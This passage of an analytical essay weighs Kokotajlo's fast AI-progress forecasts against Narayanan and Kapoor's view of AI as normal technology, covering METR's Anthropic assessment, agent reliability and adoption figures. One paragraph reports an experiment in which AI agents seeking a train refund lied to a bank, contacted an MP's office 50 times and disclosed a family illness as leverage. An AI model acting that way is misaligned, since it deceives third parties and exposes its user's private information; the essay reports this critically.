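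The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, which may be unfair to Kokotajlo. A laboratory with cheap automated researchers could change how it works, for instance by running many small experiments instead of having its best people choose a few large ones. Kokotajlo told Narayanan that one can sometimes get round a bottleneck by doing things another way. But the mix can also change in the other direction. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) estimated that coding and debugging had only ever been about a third of software engineering. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it, and he thought this part was, if anything, growing.

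If coding also takes up a third of the time in AI research, instant coding would speed up the research by a factor of 1.5 at most. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, but this doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the research.

Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a related argument about Anthropic in a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a team's output only up to a limit. A reader calculated that if other work takes half of a team's time, output can at most double. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his model. Another commenter reported that faster coding let them test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ones about as often as before.

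### Herding, and how steep a gradual curve can be

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor gave other reasons to doubt that AI research would take off, and Alexander quoted them at length in his reply for the AI Futures Project. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but they doubted that progress was keeping pace. They argued that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and by 2025 the transformer had dominated it for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations.

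Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If so, a million automated researchers might produce many papers but few new central ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor added that developers already rely heavily on AI to build AI, and they expected its role to keep growing gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives.

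Alexander accepted that AI research might one day become resistant to new ideas, as any field might, but he saw no sign of it in the measures of progress. He also agreed that there would be no single moment of sudden change. *AI 2027* has no sudden jumps, and an exponential curve is continuous. But he argued that continuous change can still be steep. He said of Mount Everest that "you still wouldn't want to ski down it", even though every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away.

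Alexander is right about this, I mean that "gradual" does not say whether a tenfold speed-up takes two years or twenty.

Herding is the better objection, since AI systems that learn from the same papers may converge on the same ideas even more than people do. But developers got from GPT-4 to the mathematical abilities of 2026 models without replacing the transformer, so a lack of new central ideas may slow progress less than Narayanan and Kapoor feared.

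Alexander added that their usual reasons for expecting slow adoption hardly apply inside an AI company, where staff are good at using AI, face little regulation, and can use the newest model immediately.

### Whose crux it is

Alexander called self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treated it as a minor point. He expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to come out able to do most of the things they thought it could not.

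In a September 2025 post in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that this was a crux for them but conceded that they could have been much more explicit about it. They pointed to obstacles outside the AI system and also argued that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, with more unsolved research problems in the way than they had realised.

In a footnote to the post, however, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes recursive self-improvement at least partly a crux, regardless of what they call it.

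Narayanan had said something similar on the Limitless Podcast that June, when Kokotajlo asked him to suppose that very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027. He answered that he and Kapoor would be "massively wrong on the timelines". If research on controlling AI had not sped up as well, he said, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. So both men think the speed of AI progress matters for safety, but they disagree about whether fast research in a laboratory would be enough to bring fast change outside it.

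### Narayanan's keynote

Narayanan gave his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, and called its second part "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". His position had shifted somewhat since 2025, when he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. He now said the framework was correct unless and until there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He took the companies racing towards it seriously, and thought they could achieve it in the lab.

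He did not think the rest of Kokotajlo's chain would follow. He distinguished recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, from AI that transforms the economy and from superintelligence, and argued that none of these implies any of the others. He said people who treat AGI and superintelligence as nearly automatic results of self-improvement were being "a little bit silly". He compared these concepts to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get closer.

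Narayanan also thought that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model might suggest many small changes to a model's design or data, and software might test them and keep the ones that work. He called this glorified hyperparameter search. Hyperparameter search is the routine tuning of a model's settings, which developers automated years ago. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of every AI researcher in the world, including the hundreds of thousands who don't work at the company that built it.

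Narayanan expected AI to stay much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Self-improvement might soon make models much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. Creativity is harder to improve this way, since nobody has a clear test for it. He suggested that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on a problem helps, and that today's AI systems can't do this. He described these ideas as hypotheses.

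This is a less generous view of AI research than he took in 2025, when he called it purely computational. He can now also object to Kokotajlo's second step, from automated coding to automated research, which he had mostly not disputed. If good research depends on a kind of creativity that developers don't know how to train, *p* will stay below 1.

Narayanan's team was already testing this by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers had addressed in a paper not yet made public. The agents could not look up the answer, and the researchers, who had thought about the problem for months, could judge the agents' work. The problems were fairly open-ended, so they required judgement as well as technical skill. This seems a better test of research taste than any benchmark with an answer key.

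### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the question so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

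METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

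METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

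Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio was suspicious of the whole exercise. He described METR as close to the industry it monitors and the report as commissioned by Anthropic. He also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

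According to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, disagreed with Anthropic and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had been exaggerating the acceleration to please investors, as Salvaggio suspects, METR would probably have found less of it than the company did.

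The finding fits Kokotajlo's first step well. It is also compatible with what Narayanan said in July, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the ones he expected AI to help with.

### The forecasts, 2024 to 2026

When Kokotajlo and Narayanan talked to Undark in November 2024, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Narayanan put the chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1%, and said one in a million would be a perfectly reasonable estimate. He said people had been wrongly predicting AGI for 70 years. He also argued that AI advances in a series of S-shaped curves, in which each new approach improves quickly and then levels off, so people in the middle of one always think progress is exponential.

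Narayanan added that Kokotajlo's story needed many things to happen, each independently unlikely. This is the weakest part of Narayanan's case, because the steps are not independent. If AI automates coding, it is more likely to automate research too.

Kokotajlo's team has changed its forecasts several times since then, and has not always forecast the same thing:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
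| November 2024 | Kokotajlo | AGI by the end of 2027: 50% |
| November 2024 | Narayanan | AGI by 2029 or 2030: at most 1% |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Events of *AI 2027* more likely around 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029: 50% |
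| November 2026 | AI Futures Project forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

An *automated coder* is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The standard for a *superhuman AI researcher* is higher, because the company would have to prefer relying on AI researchers alone to relying on the world's best human researchers without AI.

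The later dates forecast in 2025 led some readers to think that the team had abandoned its scenario. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when forecasters allow for long delays.

The forecast dates began to move closer again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the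 time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the team was less happy with this method, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knew what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, subtract one (a speed-up of 1 means no help), and project how often the remainder doubles. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

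Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. From METR's figures they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Taking 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives the same number. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any error would change the main conclusions.

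This is a big change to base on one estimate about one company. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. Even 1.7 is far below 25. In the bottleneck formula, with *s* at 30, AI would have to do about 43% of the work for a speed-up of 1.7 and more than 99% for 25. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to cover most of that distance within about a year. METR found no obvious obstacle, which supports their forecast, but an obstacle such as missing creativity might not show up until AI had taken over the easier work.

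Still, Kokotajlo's 2024 forecast looks much better now than it did a year ago, and an upper bound of 1% looks too low. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Narayanan that he would admit he was wrong if none of this had happened by 2030. Narayanan's view may be harder to test, because he and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact.

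## Whether learning from the real world limits progress

Even if Kokotajlo is right that AI will soon do AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect slow progress in much of the work that matters most. They think AI has to learn such work by doing it, among real customers, patients and drivers, and that this takes time however good the learning method is. They call this a speed limit. Cotra and Narayanan argued about it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk published in April 2025. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and has since joined METR.

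### Self-driving cars and teenage drivers

Narayanan and Kapoor grant in their essay that some AI applications have become much easier to build. Building a translation app now takes little more than a language model. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, was given little besides the rules of chess and became better than any person after a few hours of playing against itself.

Self-driving cars went through a similar loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which its developers use to improve it again. But this took more than two decades. Unlike AlphaZero, which could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, a car can kill people, so developers had to limit how far each round of driving went beyond the last.

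Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate the task. They add that gaining new scientific and social knowledge may require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy. They doubt that societies will let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and don't think societies should.

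In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argued that any limit on how fast driving can be learned must be high. A teenager who practises now and then can learn within months, and some need only 10 to 20 hours of driving to become passable. He concluded that self-driving cars took so long because AI is less data-efficient than people and needs far more examples. In his view, the argument from self-driving cars assumes that AI will never learn from less data than it needs now, or at least never from less than people need, and he saw no reason to believe either. He thought the same about social knowledge, since ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day and a more data-efficient AI could learn more from them.

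The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how objects move and how people behave. But this also supports Alexander's argument, since it means a learner who knows enough about the world needs very little practice at driving.

His reply is weaker on how anyone would know that the AI had learned. In the US, road crashes kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car had the same rate, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about *e*^(−*n*/100 million), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. To show from deaths alone that its cars were safer than human drivers, a company would therefore need them to cover about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the software had learned to drive.

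Neither side made this calculation. It is a worst case, because a company can also count injuries and near misses, which are far more common. Examiners don't require a teenager to drive 300 million miles, because they know from long experience how people who pass a driving test tend to drive afterwards. They have no such experience with a new AI system. Better data efficiency would therefore speed up the system's learning more than the testing needed to show that it is safe.

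### Cotra's case for transfer

Narayanan told Cotra that he doesn't expect developers to write code for every unusual case forever. AI can learn to handle such cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

Cotra wondered whether an AI could learn most of this more easily elsewhere. AI companies can generate practice material in games, code and simulated environments, and they can use AI in their own offices. A system that has practised enough kinds of task might get better at learning in general, and then need only a little experience of anything new. She suggested, with illustrative numbers, that after ten million rounds of various video games, an AI might need 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. A few large law firms could perhaps supply 10,000 examples, but ten million would be much harder to get.

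She also thought that companies had a motive to work this way. In her view, their main goal was a truly general system, and they were putting just enough effort into products to keep investors excited. They had little reason to struggle to build a good personal assistant now if it would be much easier once AI had sped up AI research. As a result, the public might see modest products for a few years and then suddenly something far more capable. Narayanan agreed that some executives had openly described such a strategy, but he thought they had already had to put much more work into products than they had hoped.

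They also gave different explanations for why AI agents are unreliable. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying a ticket, as well as answering questions. Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected working agents within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, cost, a poor grasp of context, and prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email hijacks the agent. He stressed the consequences of errors. He thought OpenAI's Deep Research was more useful than a shopping agent because it writes reports and doesn't take costly actions.

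Cotra suspected that much of this came from one or two missing abilities, especially noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. If AI reached human level at those, developers might not have to remove errors one kind at a time. Narayanan conceded that the gap between capability and reliability did not logically have to close slowly, but he thought it most likely would.

### Chess with a different rook

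Five months before that conversation, Narayanan had been much more certain that language models could not handle unfamiliar situations. He told Undark in November 2024 that they play chess reasonably well because the internet has records of billions of games. He said that if someone changed how the rook moves, a human player would adapt fairly well, but a language model would be "categorically incapable" of doing so.

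One clear success would refute such a strong claim, but people would first have to agree on what counts as success. A model that has read the new rule might make only legal moves and still play terribly, because the openings and exchanges it knows no longer work. A fair test would measure how much worse the model plays under the new rule and compare that with the decline in a person who was equally good at ordinary chess.

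Narayanan used the rook to illustrate a broader claim that training data strongly constrains what language models can do. That claim looks weaker now, because AI produced proofs in 2026 that were not in any training data. He has a better case if he means learning a new game by playing it, which Epoch AI found models still struggled with in July 2026. Proving theorems and learning a game through play are different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

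In 2025 he told Cotra about a simpler game. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he wins every time. When he asks why he is so good, the answer is something like "You must be really good at reading robot minds!" The model misses that the players are supposed to move simultaneously, which a chat doesn't allow. OpenAI's o3-mini identified that he was choosing his moves to counter its own, but still mixed up the turns. His intuition was that better reasoning would not make up for a poor grasp of context, but this time he added that experimental evidence would shift his view.

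### What would change their minds

Over the conversation, Narayanan accepted quite a few possible observations as evidence against his position:

- Training on games carries over to more open-ended tasks, or somebody builds truly convincing simulations of those tasks.
- Developers produce a real-world skill mostly or entirely in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or talking to a client and drafting an effective legal complaint.
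- A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.
- A model learns a new language from a phrasebook as well as if it had had extensive training data.
- Records from inside AI companies show AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money.
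- A fairly general-purpose personal assistant that works out of the box arrives in 2025 or 2026.

Cotra was less specific about what would change her view. She hoped that AI would need a lot of data for each job, because harms would then start small and people would have many chances to respond. Poor transfer from simulations should therefore reassure her, but she named no result that would settle the question. She had looked for good tests of transfer and found none. Outsiders don't know what data a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether it is learning something new or had already learned it in training.

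This stemmed from a disagreement about how much warning people would get. Narayanan expected progress to be continuous, partly by default and partly because good measurement can make it so. Cotra asked what he would do if a randomised trial found that AI could guide ordinary high school students through making smallpox. He preferred to control other bottlenecks, such as the materials, and called pausing AI one of the least effective responses. When she pressed him, he granted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and freely available models weren't just as good. That concession is bigger than his usual position suggests, but it depends on somebody running the trial.

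He also strongly supported her proposal to look inside AI companies. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment in autumn 2026, but it studied how fast research was going rather than how much authority staff were giving to AI.

### The assistant test

Cotra proposed, as an "extreme example", an assistant that would send emails, book flights and work well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be a big shift, and that his evaluation would change significantly if developers overcame the half-dozen barriers within a year or two, even for one application.

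They had not done so by late 2025. The Information (2025) reported that executives had promised a "year of agents", and that technology leaders were telling companies to lower their expectations. Early in 2026 many people tried OpenClaw, a personal agent that needs broad access to a user's accounts. Béchard (2026), in *OpenClaw*, advised readers of Scientific American to treat the agent like a new hire, giving it minimum permissions and supervising it closely.

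By autumn, reviews of AI agents were much warmer. In *How I’m Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) describes testing twelve of them in October. In one week they had booked his train tickets, briefed him on overnight emails and found an important contract he had overlooked. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using one called Instinct for email and flight tracking. He found it extremely good but worried about its access to private data. In November, according to Newsroom America, Google began rolling out a mode in which Gemini calls businesses and completes purchases, with a cap on spending.

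Assistants do worse when they can't do what the user wants. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an October experiment in which the testing company Vals AI asked six models to recover the price of a train journey after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. Grok 4.7 contacted the office of a member of parliament 50 times, and Gemini lied to a bank. One assistant told five companies about a private illness in the user's family, as leverage. The sensible thing was to give up, and anyone who hired a secretary would expect the secretary to know that.

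Narayanan's July 2026 keynote implies that nobody had yet passed the assistant test, though he did not mention it. He argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without supervision. An assistant with unrestricted use of someone's inbox and bank card would need all three. The products of late 2026 mostly fit his rule, since Google's spending cap lowers the stakes and Béchard gives up automation by supervising closely.

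His group has tried to measure the reliability that agents lack. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. A single accuracy score shows none of this. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same seven tasks in ten correctly every time, so a company can safely give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan reported in July that accuracy had risen sharply in models released over about two years, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

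He and the happy reviewers could both be right. If an assistant gets each errand right 99% of the time and runs ten errands a day, its chance of a week without a mistake is 0.99^70, or about 50%. At 99.9% per errand, the chance is 93%. A reviewer could easily have a good week with the less reliable assistant, and most users would tolerate an occasional muddled email but not a mistake with their savings.

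Judging by the tasks Cotra named, developers have met most of her test, though only towards the end of the period she set. Narayanan could fairly reply that he meant an assistant he could leave to work unsupervised. Still, in April 2025 he treated such an assistant as an unlikely surprise, and today's assistants are close enough to it that he should have moved some way towards her view.

This does not show that skills transfer as she feared, because the companies may have trained their agents specifically on email and bookings and learned from the people who used earlier versions. That would be the process Narayanan described, happening faster than he expected.

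### Skills without an answer key

METR has produced better evidence on transfer. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR made the change because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows how far the resulting skills carry over to other work.

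So far they carry over imperfectly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. These are only two tasks, and one round of results can't show how fast the gap is closing, but the results are roughly what Narayanan's view predicts.

He and Kapoor have had to concede more about long practical tasks. In the first experiment in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to step in for one of them. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for claiming that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt turned out to be thousands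 of lines long. They still accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Cotra has found even her own forecasts too slow. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours at a 50% success rate, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours by early March, with a very wide margin of error. That November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her evidence in both cases comes from software and AI research, where practice is easy and computers can check much of the work. Narayanan also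 expects fast progress there, so this evidence doesn't settle their disagreement about lawyers and wedding planners.

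## How fast AI changes the economy

Even if Cotra is right and AI learns to do a lawyer's or a wedding planner's job without years of practice in the field, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect its economic effects to take decades. Kokotajlo expects a fully automated economy about a year after superintelligence arrives. Nobody can test either forecast yet, so the two sides have also argued about how fast people are adopting AI now. That should be easier to settle, but they disagree about it too.

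### Four stages

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* for the development of products that use them. They divide the next step, *diffusion*, into two stages. Individual users first learn what a product is good for, and then organisations, laws and business models adapt to it. The reviewer for Jotwell gave a legal example in which the next large language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means convincing large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

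Something different slows each stage. Invention slows when researchers herd around popular ideas, and innovation slows because people have to learn risky work by doing it. The third stage is slow because users change their habits gradually. Narayanan told Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that the fourth stage is the slowest. It often requires many people to act together, so it can also stall. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor gave the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

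In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compared this stage to the electrification of factories. At first, factory owners mostly replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, so they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

He gave Kokotajlo an equivalent example from software. If AI could write large business programs with little help, it would be silly to make hundreds of companies fit their work to one program. Engineers would instead spend their time finding out what a single company or team wanted, and AI would write it. He expected the industry to take a couple of decades to work this out.

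### Sepsis alerts and hours of work

Narayanan and Kapoor gave two main pieces of evidence that diffusion is slow. The first came from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen with individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that in high-stakes work, diffusion lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

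Their example was a tool from the health software company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. These failures are a good reason to be cautious but an odd example of slow diffusion, since hospitals were already using the tool.

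The second piece of evidence was how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, a figure that made headlines. But most used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try.

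At both ends of that range, the productivity gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate assumes that people get about 25% more done in an hour when AI helps them. If the AI of 2024 had helped with every hour of work in the country, there would have been a one-time productivity gain of about 25%. That would be enormous by ordinary economic standards, but far less than Kokotajlo expects in his forecast, which depends on AI that does the work itself.

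For the same reason, hours of use will become a worse measure as AI agents improve. An agent that works through the night adds almost nothing to the time its user spends with AI.

### The boldest adopters

Replying for the AI Futures Project, Alexander accused Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious organisations, when the boldest ones would determine the speed of change. Just before he wrote his reply, an untested update had led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

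Alexander also thought that sepsis alerts and crime predictions were examples left over from the AI debates of the 2010s. A hospital that wants a sepsis model has to hold meetings, spend millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its staff, so even the boldest hospital will be slow to adopt one. But a doctor can check a treatment plan by typing it into ChatGPT. Alexander, who practises in the San Francisco area, said that he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly did this, with little involvement from their institutions.

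He gave these figures:

- 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.
- The share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.
- In a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% already used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to.
- 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

He expected all of these numbers to keep rising. He also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said AI was already writing 30% of the company's code.

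Alexander did not think AI's low share of work hours meant its effect was small. He pointed out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed how they shop. Several media outlets had suspected that White House staff used a chatbot to work out the tariffs of April 2025, since popular models produced much the same odd formula. The government denied this, but if it was true, a single chatbot session could have supplied American tariff rates for many countries.

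The *AI 2027* team's argument relies mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Alexander acknowledged that AI would meet more obstacles in industry, especially where it needed robots and rebuilt factories. He noted that the US Defense Department had just signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies, which in the *AI 2027* scenario did not happen until late 2026.

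### Where the figures come from

The figure for doctors is the weakest of Alexander's four. It appears to come from a poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) described the poll, which included just over 100 doctors, all of whom already used general-purpose chatbots. So 76% of doctors who used chatbots, not 76% of all doctors, used them for clinical decisions. Of them, 97% said they did some checking of the answers.

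A survey of British general practitioners, *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, did not limit its sample to doctors who already used chatbots. DailyAI's *AI in the doctor's office* (2024) reported that 20% of the survey's 1,006 respondents used generative AI in their practice. If American doctors had used chatbots at the same rate, 76% of chatbot users would have been about 15% of all American doctors. Alexander said 76% felt right to him, but doctors who work near OpenAI's headquarters are not a typical sample.

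The figure for lawyers holds up better. LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024) took it from an annual report by Clio, which sells software to law firms. Clio surveyed 1,028 American legal professionals in June 2024, according to its *Highlights from the Legal Trends Report*. But the 79% had adopted AI "to some extent", as Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI* explained. Of that group, 8% reported universal adoption and 34% minimal adoption, or about 6% and 27% of all respondents. Adopters mostly used general tools not designed for lawyers. This fits Alexander's view that chatbots don't need the slow, specialised purchasing that a sepsis model does.

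The numbers that the two sides exchanged, including two from Narayanan and Kapoor's later reply, measure quite different things:

| Figure | Share of whom, or of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Doctors who already used chatbots | Any use in clinical decisions |
| 11% to 12% | American doctors, 2023 and 2024 | AI assistance with diagnosis |
| 79% | American legal professionals | Any adoption of AI |
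| 62% | Programmers in Stack Overflow's survey | Current use for coding |
| 51% | Government employees | Use at least several times a week |
| 40% | American adults | Any use of generative AI |
| 0.5% to 3.5% | American work hours | Hours that AI assisted |
| Under 1% | ChatGPT users | Use of a "thinking" model on a given day |

The figures of 79%, 62% and 40% are the most alike because each counts people who use AI at all. They are evidence that AI has spread widely, but they don't conflict with the estimate of work hours, since most people could use AI and still spend very little of their day on it. Only the figure for government employees measures how often people use AI, and it doesn't measure how long they use it each time, which might be only two minutes.

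### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that people who call adoption rapid usually mean deployment. A company can now make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people almost immediately, but those people may not use it, or may not use it for anything important.

They were especially scornful of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Two months is too short for people to change how they work. The chart also compared ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends have joined, and with services that launched by invitation or with a small catalogue. Threads, a social network that grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, turned out to be "something of a dud".

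Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Both are enthusiastic users themselves and found this depressing.

The number is weaker evidence for their view than it seems. They also reported that use of thinking models rose dramatically within weeks once GPT-5 began choosing a suitable model for each question automatically, something users had not learned to do themselves in a year. Better products can evidently remove some of the obstacles in the third stage, and AI companies can improve their products quickly. It is harder to see how a software update would remove the obstacles in the fourth stage.

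Narayanan and Kapoor cited American Medical Association surveys that had found a majority of doctors used AI, much of it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor thought asking for a second opinion was sensible, because even unreliable AI can catch errors, and they saw no sign that doctors were handing their decisions over to ChatGPT.

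They described the 12% a little too precisely. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) gives the Association's category as "assistive diagnosis", which could include software other than chatbots. A doctor who asked ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan, as Alexander did, might not have ticked it. The figure is a much better estimate for all doctors than 76%, but it doesn't measure quite what either side was arguing about.

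In the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had been wrong to dismiss the widespread feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They had argued that people always find the change they are living through bigger than the ones they have already adapted to, but they now wrote that this bias might be only a small part of the explanation.

The internet's slow rollout in the 1990s gave people time to get used to it. They waited for computers to get cheaper, and many practised at work or at a friend's house before buying one. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that this had probably made AI spread slightly faster, but insisted that the spread felt far faster than it was.

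### Doctors in 2026

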